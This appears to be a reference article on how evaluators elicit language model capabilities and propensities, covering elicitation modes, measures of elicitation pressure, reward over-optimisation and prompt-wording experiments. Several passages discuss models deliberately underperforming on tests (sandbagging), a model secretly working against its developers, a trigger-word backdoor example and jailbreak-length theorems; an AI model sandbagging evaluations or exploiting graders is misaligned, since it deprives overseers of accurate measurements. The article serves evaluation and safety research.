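# Elicitation modes and elicitation pressure in evaluating language models

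## Elicitation: techniques, modes and pressure

In language model evaluation, elicitation is everything an evaluator does to a trained model or its test setup to bring out a behaviour or ability. Evaluators test models to compare products, track progress and judge whether a model needs safeguards before release. Their scores depend on the model, but also on the wording of the prompt, the settings of the software running the model, the tools it can use, the number of attempts and any extra training before the test. The same model can therefore fail a task in a simple test and pass it in a more elaborate one.

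*We need a science of evals*, a January 2024 post by the testing organisation Apollo Research, describes a then-recent case in which the ranking of two models depended on the answering procedure. Google used a new procedure to get a record score for its new model Gemini Ultra on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, putting it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4. When both models instead answered every question 32 times and the majority answer counted, GPT-4 came out ahead. Days later, Microsoft published a prompting technique, Medprompt, and used it to narrowly beat Gemini Ultra's record.

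### What a language model does with a prompt

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually short words or pieces of longer ones. Given a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. Any change to the text so far changes the probabilities of everything that follows, which is why prompts matter so much.

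Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature T the sampling program raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 at a temperature (T) of 1, they have probabilities of about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 at T = 2. At T = 0, the program always takes the most likely token. At any higher temperature, two runs on the same prompt can differ because each answer is a sample from a distribution. A model that fails a task on one attempt may therefore solve it on the next.

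The probabilities come from training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on prompts paired with example answers to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores come from people's preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most chat products have gone through both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and an evaluator with access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can apply more of either before a test.

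Few-shot examples are solved instances of a task that the evaluator places in the prompt before the real question. A chain of thought is a passage of intermediate steps that the model writes before its final answer. It helps because each step becomes part of the input for the next. A scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the program that lets a model act in steps with tools and memory. It passes the model's output to a tool such as a command line or search engine, feeds the result back to the model, and keeps notes when the text grows too long.

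### Which technique, which mode, how much pressure

Descriptions of a test often fail to distinguish which technique the evaluator used, what the aim was, and how much pressure the evaluator applied. A project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, separated the three in a taxonomy of evaluations in early 2024, and *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations*, a post from the same project, applies the scheme. The project released its work unfinished and warned that the contributors were not especially satisfied with its quality. The three-way distinction is still the most useful part of the work, because technique, aim and pressure can vary independently. An evaluator can use the same technique for opposite aims, or pursue one aim with ten samples or ten thousand.

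Elicitation techniques that don't change the model's weights are either static modifications or algorithmic augmentations. A static modification is a fixed change to the input, such as a set of few-shot examples or an instruction to reason step by step. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, observe that most prompting strategies are templates, pre-written text into which the evaluator inserts each test question. An algorithmic augmentation is a procedure added around the model, such as a decoding strategy, a vote over repeated samples, or calls to outside tools. In best-of-N sampling, a common augmentation, the evaluator draws N answers and keeps the one a scoring rule ranks highest.

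An evaluator can print a template in full, and it adds little to the cost of each question beyond some extra tokens. An augmentation is software with its own settings, and its cost rises with every extra sample or step. Carro and colleagues include many of those settings in the "operational context" of a test, along with the type of access (a raw API or a finished assistant) and the limits on tokens and queries.

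Fine-tuning belongs to neither sort, since it changes the model itself. Evaluators may train on examples from the same distribution as the test questions or use reinforcement learning on the task. Activation steering, a rarer technique, leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal signals as it runs. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* describes an experiment on Meta's Llama 2 in which the researcher recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of flattering and non-flattering answers and averaged the differences. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity during a run increased or decreased its tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear. Serious testing usually combines several techniques. In its guidelines, METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomy, asks for at least basic fine-tuning together with the best available scaffold.

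### Capability and propensity

A test can measure a model's capability, which is what it can do under suitable elicitation, or its propensity, which is what it tends to do when several behaviours are open to it. Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) gives an example of each. A model's score on the SAT, the American university entrance exam, reflects capability. How easily a user can jailbreak the model, meaning get past its refusals with a crafted prompt, reflects what Hubinger calls alignment and other writers call propensity. A model may be capable of something it tends not to do. For example, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, usually declined to write discriminatory text, but jailbreaks showed that it could.

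*Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* defines propensities as relative priorities between kinds of behaviour. The evaluator usually sorts possible behaviours into groups, such as honest and dishonest answers, and counts how often the model's output falls into each. A capability test has the same form, with success and failure as the groups. A propensity test sorts behaviours at least partly by something other than skill, which can make scoring harder. A marker can usually tell whether a sum is right from the final answer alone, but judging power-seeking may require seeing all the steps the model took, and two reasonable markers may draw the boundary in different places.

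Many tests measure more than one property at once. To answer truthfully, for example, a model has to be honest and know the truth. If its knowledge grows while its honesty stays constant, its truthfulness score will rise, and a reader may conclude that the model has become more honest. One remedy is to keep only the questions whose answers the model has been shown to know.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, gives up on drawing a precise line between the two concepts. It defines a capability by its use in risk assessment, as an upper bound on the score a model will reach on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. The evaluator picks the measure of harm (say, the number of security holes a coding model slips into a company's software each month), builds a safer stand-in task, elicits the model's best performance on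 it, and extrapolates to the real setting. This approach suits someone deciding whether to release a model, but it relies heavily on the elicitation step.

### Neutral, best-case and worst-case mode

In neutral mode the evaluator elicits as little as possible, to see what the model does by default. Some prompt is unavoidable, so a sensible choice is the plain wording an ordinary user would type. Whether a test is neutral also depends on which model the evaluator wants to study, because nearly every chat model has had RLHF, which strongly pushes it towards certain behaviour. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* treats a plain test of an RLHF-trained model as neutral if the evaluator wants to study that model, but not if the evaluator wants to study the raw model underneath, because the RLHF then counts as elicitation.

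Best-case mode aims for the highest performance the model can reach on a task. Worst-case mode, or red teaming, searches for inputs or changes that produce the most harmful or unwanted behaviour. The two modes treat refusals differently, even on a harmful task such as breaking into a server, where they can look the same because the model's success is the bad outcome. A best-case test of hacking skill tries to remove refusals, which would hide the skill, for example by using a version of the model that has no refusal training. A red team that tests the released product leaves the refusals in place and tries to get round them.

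The taxonomy adds two unusual modes, both from a comment by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on *We need a science of evals*. Greenblatt divided capability tests by who does the eliciting and when. Current elicitation covers what people could get the model to do with today's tools. Future elicitation covers what they could get it to do some years after its wide release, with the best tools of that time. Self-elicitation covers what a model secretly working against its developers could do if it "wanted to".

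Evaluators cannot run a test in the future mode because the techniques do not exist yet. The mode still matters because someone who steals a model's weights today can keep applying better techniques to them for years. Evaluators can at least study the trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute considers elicitation experiments a promising proxy for future capabilities, and one that may take few resources. Redwood Research suggests repeating the tests periodically as scaffolds and training methods improve. This works only while the developer keeps the weights secure and can still react to a bad result.

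Self-elicitation is harder for testers to simulate than elicitation by users. A model might do better with a strategy of its own than with anything the testers thought to prompt or demonstrate. It might also sandbag, or deliberately underperform in a test. Redwood Research therefore distinguishes elicitation that covers what human users could get a model to do from elicitation that covers what the model might do on its own initiative when real inputs trigger it. A red team can play the users, but the developer has to build a substitute for the model that behaves at least as dangerously as the real one might, and then argue that the substitute is pessimistic enough. Hubinger had already doubted in 2023 that tests without task-specific fine-tuning would stay reliable for more advanced systems.

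### Why capability tests push and propensity tests often do not

Scores on a task can be ranked, with nine solved problems better than eight, so an evaluator who asks what a model can do will seek the highest score the budget allows. A low score after little effort is weak evidence, because a better prompt may raise it, whereas a legitimate success remains valid whatever happens in later runs. The best score therefore proves only that the model can do at least this well. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists the inability to establish upper bounds on capabilities among the fundamental limits of current evaluation, and Redwood Research's definition requires an upper bound.

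Evaluators may need the upper bound less than they think. One commenter under *We need a science of evals* argued that a single documented setup in which a model did something alarming can already influence policy, and that testers should get very quick at finding such setups. The commenter compared this to aircraft safety, which depends on engineers knowing the conditions in which aircraft fly and doesn't require proof of what an aircraft could never do. The commenter conceded that the comparison is weak because the situations in which people use language models can't be described with a handful of variables, as most flying conditions can.

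Propensity tests usually run in neutral mode because they measure how the model behaves when nobody is pushing it. An evaluator who tunes a prompt until the model lies learns that such a prompt exists, but learns little about how often the model lies to users. For safety-critical propensities, *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* considers worst-case mode more appropriate, and it notes with some surprise that few propensity tests used it at the time. This exception seems right. If a model sabotages its user's work in one conversation out of a million, a neutral sample of a thousand conversations will almost certainly miss it, but a popular product will quickly reach a million conversations. The post also guesses, without offering data, that worst-case testing would make trends across models easier to predict, because an extreme setting is easier to hold constant than a moderate one.

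### How much pressure

Elicitation pressure is how much optimisation the evaluator applies to produce a behaviour, measured in samples, tokens, compute, training examples or information. *We need a science of evals* proposed reporting it in statements such as "the behaviour first appeared after 10^10 arithmetic operations of search with the best known methods". *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* uses the same idea to measure propensity, which it treats as stronger when less steering is needed to bring a behaviour to a given frequency. Both proposals are hard to apply because evaluators have no agreed way to compare different kinds of pressure, such as a thousand samples and a hundred training examples.

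Elicitation pressure is easy to confuse with situational pressure, the stress that a test scenario contains, such as a deadline or a threat to shut the model down. A researcher who writes a very stressful scenario in one attempt and runs it once applies hardly any elicitation pressure, while one who revises the scenario five hundred times until the model misbehaves applies a lot.

The pressure an evaluator needs to apply depends on whom they represent. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Redwood Research gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors. Such a team is probably larger and more skilled per head than the lone-wolf terrorists it represents, but it could not match the whole open-source community. If testers apply less pressure than the people they represent would, they leave an elicitation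 gap, which is the difference between the score they measured and the score better elicitation would have given.

### An invented example

The model and numbers in this example are made up. A tester asks one model the same 200 questions about medicines in three modes. Each question has a reference answer that a pharmacist has checked.

| Mode | What the tester does | Correct out of 200 | Question the number answers |
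|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Types each question once, as a patient would, with default settings | 142 (71%) | What does an ordinary patient get? |
| Best case | Adds five worked examples, gives the model a drug database, takes the majority answer over 20 attempts | 182 (91%) | What could a company build with this model? |
| Worst case | Rewords each question up to 50 times without changing the right answer, and counts it as correct only if every version gets a correct answer | 62 (31%) | How many answers survive a determined search for a bad wording? |

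A hospital that bought the model because of the 91% but installed it without the database should expect results nearer to 71%. A journalist would be mistaken to report that the model gets 69% of medical questions wrong, because that figure comes from trying fifty wordings of each question and keeping the worst reply, which patients do not do.

The results also depend on how much pressure the tester applies within each mode. The best-case result might drop to 172 if the model had one attempt per question instead of 20. Trying only five rewordings instead of 50 might raise the worst-case result to 104, which would make the same model look more robust. The tester would also have to choose the five worked examples without looking at the model's results on these 200 questions, which makes the 200 a held-out set. Otherwise, part of the 182 would come from a prompt that happens to fit those questions.

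## Theory: measuring elicitation pressure and what a score can prove

The tester in the invented example made 20 attempts per question in best-case mode and tried up to 50 rewordings in worst-case mode. Which mode applied more elicitation pressure depends on whether we measure pressure by the evaluator's effort, by how far the model's behaviour moved, or by how much its score rose.

| Unit | What it measures | What it leaves out |
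|---|---|---|
| Samples | Attempts made, or prompts tried | The length and cost of each attempt |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | The size of the model, and any training before the test |
| Compute | Arithmetic operations, in sampling and training alike | Human work |
| Labelled examples | Demonstrations or judgements used in training | The quality of each example |
| Description length | Bits needed to write down the prompt or the change to the weights | The work of finding it |
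| KL divergence | Distance between the model's old and new output distributions | Whether the movement improved anything |
| Compute-equivalent gain | The improvement, expressed as extra training compute | The effort behind the improvement |

### Counting effort

The number of samples is the easiest figure to report. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.01, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance. But "100 samples" can mean a hundred one-word answers or a hundred agent runs of several hours each. Counting tokens removes that ambiguity for a single model. Counting compute also allows comparison between models of different sizes and includes any fine-tuning.

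However, compute doesn't measure the human labour that goes into elicitation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a verifier, a model that rates solutions to mathematics problems, whose training data contained 800,000 human judgements of single reasoning steps. Training the verifier took roughly 0.001% of the compute used to train the underlying model, but at five seconds per judgement, the labelling alone would take over 1,100 hours.

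Description length is the number of bits needed to write down what the evaluator added. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most 20 × log₂(100,000), or about 332 bits. Description length helps check whether an ability came from the model or from the elicitation. An answer key to 200 questions with four options each takes 400 bits, so a 332-bit prompt can't contain all of it. Fine-tuning can add far more information than a prompt, unless the evaluator trains very few parameters. But description length is a poor measure of search effort. A random six-digit code takes 20 bits to write down, but someone who doesn't know it may need a million guesses to find it.

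### KL divergence and best-of-N sampling

KL divergence measures how far elicitation has moved the model's answers. If P is the original distribution over answers and Q is the distribution after elicitation, then

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) ln(Q(y)/P(y)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. If the model gave an answer half the time and now always gives it, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it gave the answer once in a thousand attempts and now always gives it, the divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats.

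For best-of-N sampling, researchers have long used a simple formula:

KL ≤ ln N − (N − 1)/N

This comes to 1.84 nats for N = 16, 5.91 for N = 1,000 and 10.0 for N = 60,000. Because of the logarithm, each further tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3 nats.

The formula follows from ranking all the model's possible answers by score and giving each one a percentile u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, so its density is 1. The best of N draws lands below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N, so its density is N·u^(N−1). This is also the ratio Q/P, because the single draw's density is 1. The logarithm of the ratio is ln N + (N − 1)·ln u. For the best of N draws, ln u averages −1/N, so the logarithm averages ln N − (N − 1)/N.

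The derivation treats every draw as a different answer, but real models repeat themselves, and drawing the same answer again doesn't move the distribution. The formula is therefore only an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, after several earlier papers had treated the formula as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. However many samples the evaluator draws, the true divergence can't exceed ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), the value it would reach if the good answer always won. At N = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91 nats, more than eight times that limit.

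Beirami and colleagues also show that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula's error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. The formula is therefore accurate for long essays, whose exact wording almost never recurs. It can badly overstate the pressure for a multiple-choice test in which the model outputs one letter.

### How much prompting it takes

Prompts can move a model much further than sampling for the same effort, at least under certain assumptions. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about the length of prompt that makes a model misbehave. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good) and write the model's output distribution as a mixture:

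P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component with weight α, and P₊ is a well-behaved one. The theorem has three conditions:

- The weight α is above zero, however small.
- The components stay distinguishable. On average, each new sentence drawn from P₋ is more probable under P₋ than under P₊ by more than β nats, however much text has gone before.
- P₋ goes on behaving badly after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.

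If all three hold, then for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4).

In the proof, the prompt consists of sentences drawn from P₋, the bad component. Each sentence multiplies the odds that the text comes from P₋ by at least e^β on average. After enough sentences, the model's continuations are almost entirely those of P₋.

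In experiments on Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues found plausible values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With ln(1/α) = 20, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 4.7, so five sentences are enough to bring out a component with a weight of about two in a billion. Defences only increase the prompt length an attacker needs. If the developer draws N answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs ln N / β more sentences, or about 1.4 for N = 1,000 and β = 5. A fixed instruction to behave well increases the required length roughly in proportion to the length of the instruction.

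The theorem requires the model to contain a component that keeps producing the behaviour after any prompt. It is popularly read as saying that some prompt can elicit any behaviour with non-zero probability, and the paper's abstract comes close to that wording, although it limits the claim to the framework. But a non-zero probability isn't enough. At a temperature of 1, a language model gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including a correct proof of an unsolved mathematical problem, but that doesn't mean it contains a component that keeps producing correct proofs. The result therefore fits styles and personas learned from training text much better than abilities.

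Even with the theorem, someone still has to find the prompt. The researchers had no way to extract a real P₋ from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and drew the sentences for their prompts from that copy. These prompts undid the chat model's good behaviour after about three sentences, roughly as many as the theory suggested. This supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show that real models are mixtures of the required kind.

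### Why no common scale exists

The example with α at two in a billion also shows how much a measurement of elicitation pressure depends on its unit. An evaluator who waited for the bad component to appear by chance would need about 485 million samples, while one with the right prompt would need only five sentences. Both routes lead to the same behaviour, at most 20 nats from where the model started, so the KL divergence is the same for both even though waiting takes far more work.

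KL divergence can also differ when the results are the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-N sampling with reinforcement learning and found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Best-of-N searches close to the original model, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of N. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model as altered by earlier steps, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Training can change a model's style a lot without affecting the score, and a small, well-aimed change can transform its behaviour. The paper concluded that KL divergence is a good measure within one method but shouldn't be used to compare methods.

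Newer work confirms that some methods raise the average score more than others for the same KL divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derived the largest possible rise for a given divergence. In tests on safety and summarisation, best-of-N came close to this limit, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short.

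An evaluator can estimate the limit before training, using only scored samples from the original model. The evaluator gives each sample a weight that rises exponentially with its score, then compares the weighted average score with the unweighted average. This comparison could show how much room is left for better elicitation. It is less reliable for dangerous abilities, because a finite set of samples may not include the rare answers that matter most.

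For now, evaluators do better to report samples, tokens, training data and human hours side by side than to convert them into one number.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Compute-equivalent gain compares results, which avoids the problem of comparing efforts. An evaluator measures the score that a model trained with compute C gets using some technique, then estimates C′, the training compute a model would need to get the same score without the technique. The gain is C′/C.

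On a benchmark of mathematical word problems, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters, or weights, wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a verifier picked one. This beat a model with 175 billion parameters that answered without a verifier. Training the larger model had taken about 26 times more compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute by more than 26 times. Writing and checking the solutions took about 200 times more compute per question.

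Davidson and colleagues collected such comparisons for tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among solutions, and fine-tuning data. It is easy to misremember their finding as a range of 5 to 20. They found that most techniques gave more than a fivefold gain and that some gave more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training compute. Some of their estimates are:

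| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot examples | Above 26 | SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks; lower elsewhere |
| Chain of thought | Above 9 | Many benchmarks |
| 1,000 times more samples | Above 100 | Programming problems, on top of other techniques |
| Instruction training with human feedback | Above 3,900 | Human preference ratings; no gain on many other benchmarks |

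These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on other researchers' published results, and people who invent a technique tend to test it where it does well. A very high gain can also mean that extra training compute hardly helps on that benchmark, so almost any technique would show a large gain. A fitted curve for Minerva, a mathematics model, gave a gain of 1.2 million, and the researchers call some of their fitted values implausible. The measure is meaningless for agent tasks that no model can do without tools.

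Gains from several techniques probably don't multiply. If they did, five techniques that were each equivalent to 10 times more training compute would together be equivalent to 100,000 times more. The survey also covers models from 2023 and earlier, so its figures don't carry over to current models, which developers already train to reason in steps and use tools. It still supports the general point that cheap work after training can improve a model as much as a large increase in training compute.

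### When more pressure makes the result worse

The assumption so far that a higher score means a better result fails when the grader is imperfect, because strong pressure also produces answers that exploit the grader's mistakes. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the graded score keeps rising while true quality falls.

Gao and colleagues measured the effect at OpenAI. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a model that scores answers) instead. This "gold" model compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the results. They then used best-of-N sampling or reinforcement learning to get high scores from a small reward model, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

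The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curves were

best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

where R is the gold score relative to the original model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and its training data. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. An evaluator who applies four times the KL divergence of the peak therefore ends up with answers no better than the original ones, even though the small reward model rates them highly. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and then ran a test up to N = 60,000 that agreed with it.

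Random error in the grader explains part of this. If a graded score is the true quality plus independent noise, and the two vary equally, only half of any rise in the graded score is real. But such noise can't make true quality go down, so the small reward models must have had other kinds of error. Larger reward models and more training data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

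*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements to stand in for true quality. The reinforcement learning formula above fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

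How much pressure a grader can take depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the largest achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K passes about ln M, more pressure brings no further benefit and may do harm. Better data helps very slowly. Taken at face value, the law means that if a thousand comparisons support a certain improvement, doubling it takes about a trillion.

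They tested the part about M using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and much smaller graders trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest grader, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and plain ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to choose between them. The square root fit better for the two larger graders. No humans took part, and the researchers list a test with human preferences as future work.

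Monteiro Paes and colleagues present their exact limit as disproving the square-root dependence on KL divergence in these laws, but the two conflict only in some cases. If the scores of a model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, as Aouad and colleagues assume, the exact limit simplifies to σ√(2·KL). With pass-or-fail scores, the square root fails once the KL divergence is large enough, because no model can pass more than 100% of the time.

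A capability test that uses another model as judge carries the same risk. The evaluator can guard against it by having a better grader, such as an expert or a set of hidden software tests, check some of the selected answers at several levels of pressure. If the two graders' scores start to diverge, further rises in the judge's score are no longer evidence of ability.

### From a lower bound to an upper bound

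If the grader is reliable and the elicitation didn't supply the ability itself, the best score an evaluator finds is a lower bound on the model's capability. Redwood Research gives the example of training a model to behave harmfully whenever "2024" appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn this. Success after such training shows what the training can teach, but little about what the model could do before.

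Repeated failure puts an upper bound on a model's success rate, but only for the prompt, scaffold and settings tested. If a model fails 300 independent attempts at a task, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its success rate under those conditions is below 1%, since a model with a 1% success rate would fail all 300 only about 5% of the time. To put a bound on the model's capability, the evaluator also needs a reason to think that nothing untried would work better.

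Hubinger, in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, looks for that reason in the training that precedes a test, and distinguishes three cases.

| Training before the test | What the evaluator must assume | Trust in a low score |
|---|---|---|
| None on the task | The model's answers already show its ability | Low for advanced models |
| Reinforcement learning on the task | The model tries a successful approach at least occasionally | Moderate |
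| Fine-tuning on data like the test | Training can correct the model's failures | High |

Without fine-tuning, nothing in the procedure penalises a wrong answer, so the evaluator needs another basis for the assumption. To fine-tune on data like the test, the evaluator might collect multiple-choice questions about biological weapons, split them at random into two sets, train the model on one and test it on the other. Training then directly corrects each wrong answer the model gives.

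Reinforcement learning is for tasks that people can grade but can't demonstrate. Hubinger's example is a model that has to rent cloud computers and train other models on them. Training can reward only what the model tries, so if no attempt succeeds, the score stays at zero even if the model could do the task. A partial remedy is to fine-tune first on easier demonstrations that people can produce, then use reinforcement learning to go further. Hubinger is mainly concerned with deliberate underperformance by the model, and considers it easy without fine-tuning and very difficult when the training data resemble the test. But each assumption can also fail by accident.

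Both kinds of fine-tuning measure only capability. A model trained to do something will tend to do it, so the result can't show how often the model would have done it without that fine-tuning.

### Testing the argument for an upper bound

Redwood Research agrees that fine-tuning can help but is less confident in it. Its post treats what people could extract from a model as simpler to bound, and considers only a fixed period in which the model and its surroundings don't change. A red team can keep up with small groups of malicious users from one period to the next because both can read the same published research.

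Bounding the capabilities a model could show in deployment is harder, since nobody can list every input in advance. One approach is to prompt a helpful-only model, a version that developers have trained to follow all instructions, including harmful ones. The developer lists the ways the model might underperform, argues that the training removed most of them, and gives separate evidence that the rest are unlikely. Training that included some harmful tasks should remove an aversion to harmful tasks, but it may not remove other problems. For example, a model that has learned to imitate people might answer as a person would, even where it has a better method. The list is the weakest part of this argument because no test can show that it is complete.

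The alternative is to fine-tune on the specific ability, which requires three premises.

**One premise is that a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks.** A random split guarantees this only when there are many tasks. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks, split evenly between training and testing. If the only task that triggers the problem is in the test set, training doesn't address it. Evaluators may also deliberately make the two sets different to avoid teaching the ability they want to measure, which weakens the premise further. Long answers create a subtler mismatch, because the model continues a person's text when it trains on demonstrations but continues its own text during the test.

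**The training signal penalises underperformance.** This depends on whether people can recognise or demonstrate the best the model could do. People have some advantage because they can spend a week on a task that an AI agent finishes in five minutes. But the best approach for a model may differ from a human's. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents called the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to copy the experts could have lowered their scores. Reinforcement learning lets the model find its own approach, but if people can't judge the result, the model may learn to exploit their mistakes, which is a form of over-optimisation.

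The claim that **training removes whatever it penalises** has decent support where the penalised behaviour has a simple cause. Removing refusals takes very few examples, and Redwood Research expects other simple habits to disappear as easily. But complex skills may need more demonstrations than a developer can afford. A failure that occurs on one task in a thousand barely affects the average training error, so training may leave it in place. Future models might also learn over weeks of use by updating a memory, and developers might be unable to train that ability directly.

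These objections are also the post's reply to Hubinger, who sees a model's interference with its own training as the main threat to fine-tuning and expects such interference to remain difficult until models are well beyond human level. Redwood Research worries more about "boring failures", such as too few examples or demonstrations of the wrong strategy. The reply is persuasive because these failures require no unusual ability in the model and can affect tests today. On reinforcement learning, the two largely agree that a model's failure to try a promising approach is often fixable. A person can suggest the approach and check whether the model follows it.

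Researchers can test whether the premises hold for a given model by hiding an ability on purpose, as with password-locked models, and checking whether elicitation recovers it. However, this test can confirm only that elicitation reaches a level the researchers already knew the model could reach. It can't cover an ability that nobody has managed to bring out.

Evaluators usually deal with the remaining doubt by adding a safety margin. Davidson and colleagues recommend using the best available techniques, treating the result as a lower bound, and starting protective measures before the score reaches a dangerous level. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, which they cite, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and was treated as having reached a threshold if it passed half the tasks.

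The right size for the margin depends on how much elicitation will improve while the model is in use, especially if its weights are public or someone steals them. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate this from the growth of compute-equivalent gain over time. They got only very rough figures and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. As a next step, they proposed measuring how well techniques combine, directly on tests of dangerous abilities.

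## Experiments on prompt wording and prompt optimisation

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many tasks from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added intermediate steps to the examples and got much better results on reasoning tasks. Later that year, Kojima and colleagues found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" had a similar effect without any examples. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, found that scores also depended on formatting unrelated to the task. They changed only the separators, spacing, capital letters and similar features of few-shot prompts, and scores differed by up to 76 percentage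 points between formats on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

### Whether asking for reasoning still helps

By 2024 the gains from chain-of-thought prompting had become harder to reproduce. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) reports a replication in which the largest improvement on any benchmark was 2.78 points, which was not statistically significant. This is probably because developers had begun training models on worked solutions, so the models wrote out their steps whether or not the prompt asked for them.

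Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* on three 2024 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Mathstral, a mathematics specialist; Qwen2.5, a general model with strong reasoning results; and Llama 3.1, a general model without an emphasis on reasoning. All three answered GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

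| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with solved examples from the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

Solved examples helped Llama, which sometimes gave its answer first and then tried to justify it, but they lowered the scores of the other two models. Pushkin and colleagues think the examples distract a model that already reasons well, because it has to copy someone else's style and format. Mathstral's score recovered to as much as 83.6% when they used its own correct solutions as the examples, which supports this explanation. Mathstral's developers had published a score of 77.1%, almost 7 points below its score when given only the problem, so the usual few-shot test left an elicitation gap in the developers' own results.

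Newer reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, respond even less to such requests. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight of them 1,037 questions from the American law school entrance exam. One prompt just asked for the answer, another described an expert and a detailed method of reasoning, and a third allowed only a single letter in response. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

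Scores that close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to matter. Two small models that scored around 60% also showed no significant effect, but their results were too noisy to rule out a difference of two points. Requiring a single-letter answer had little effect because the models reason in a separate phase before they write the answer, without needing a prompt to start. Accuracy fell by up to 8 points when Ku switched that phase off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, so the reasoning still matters.

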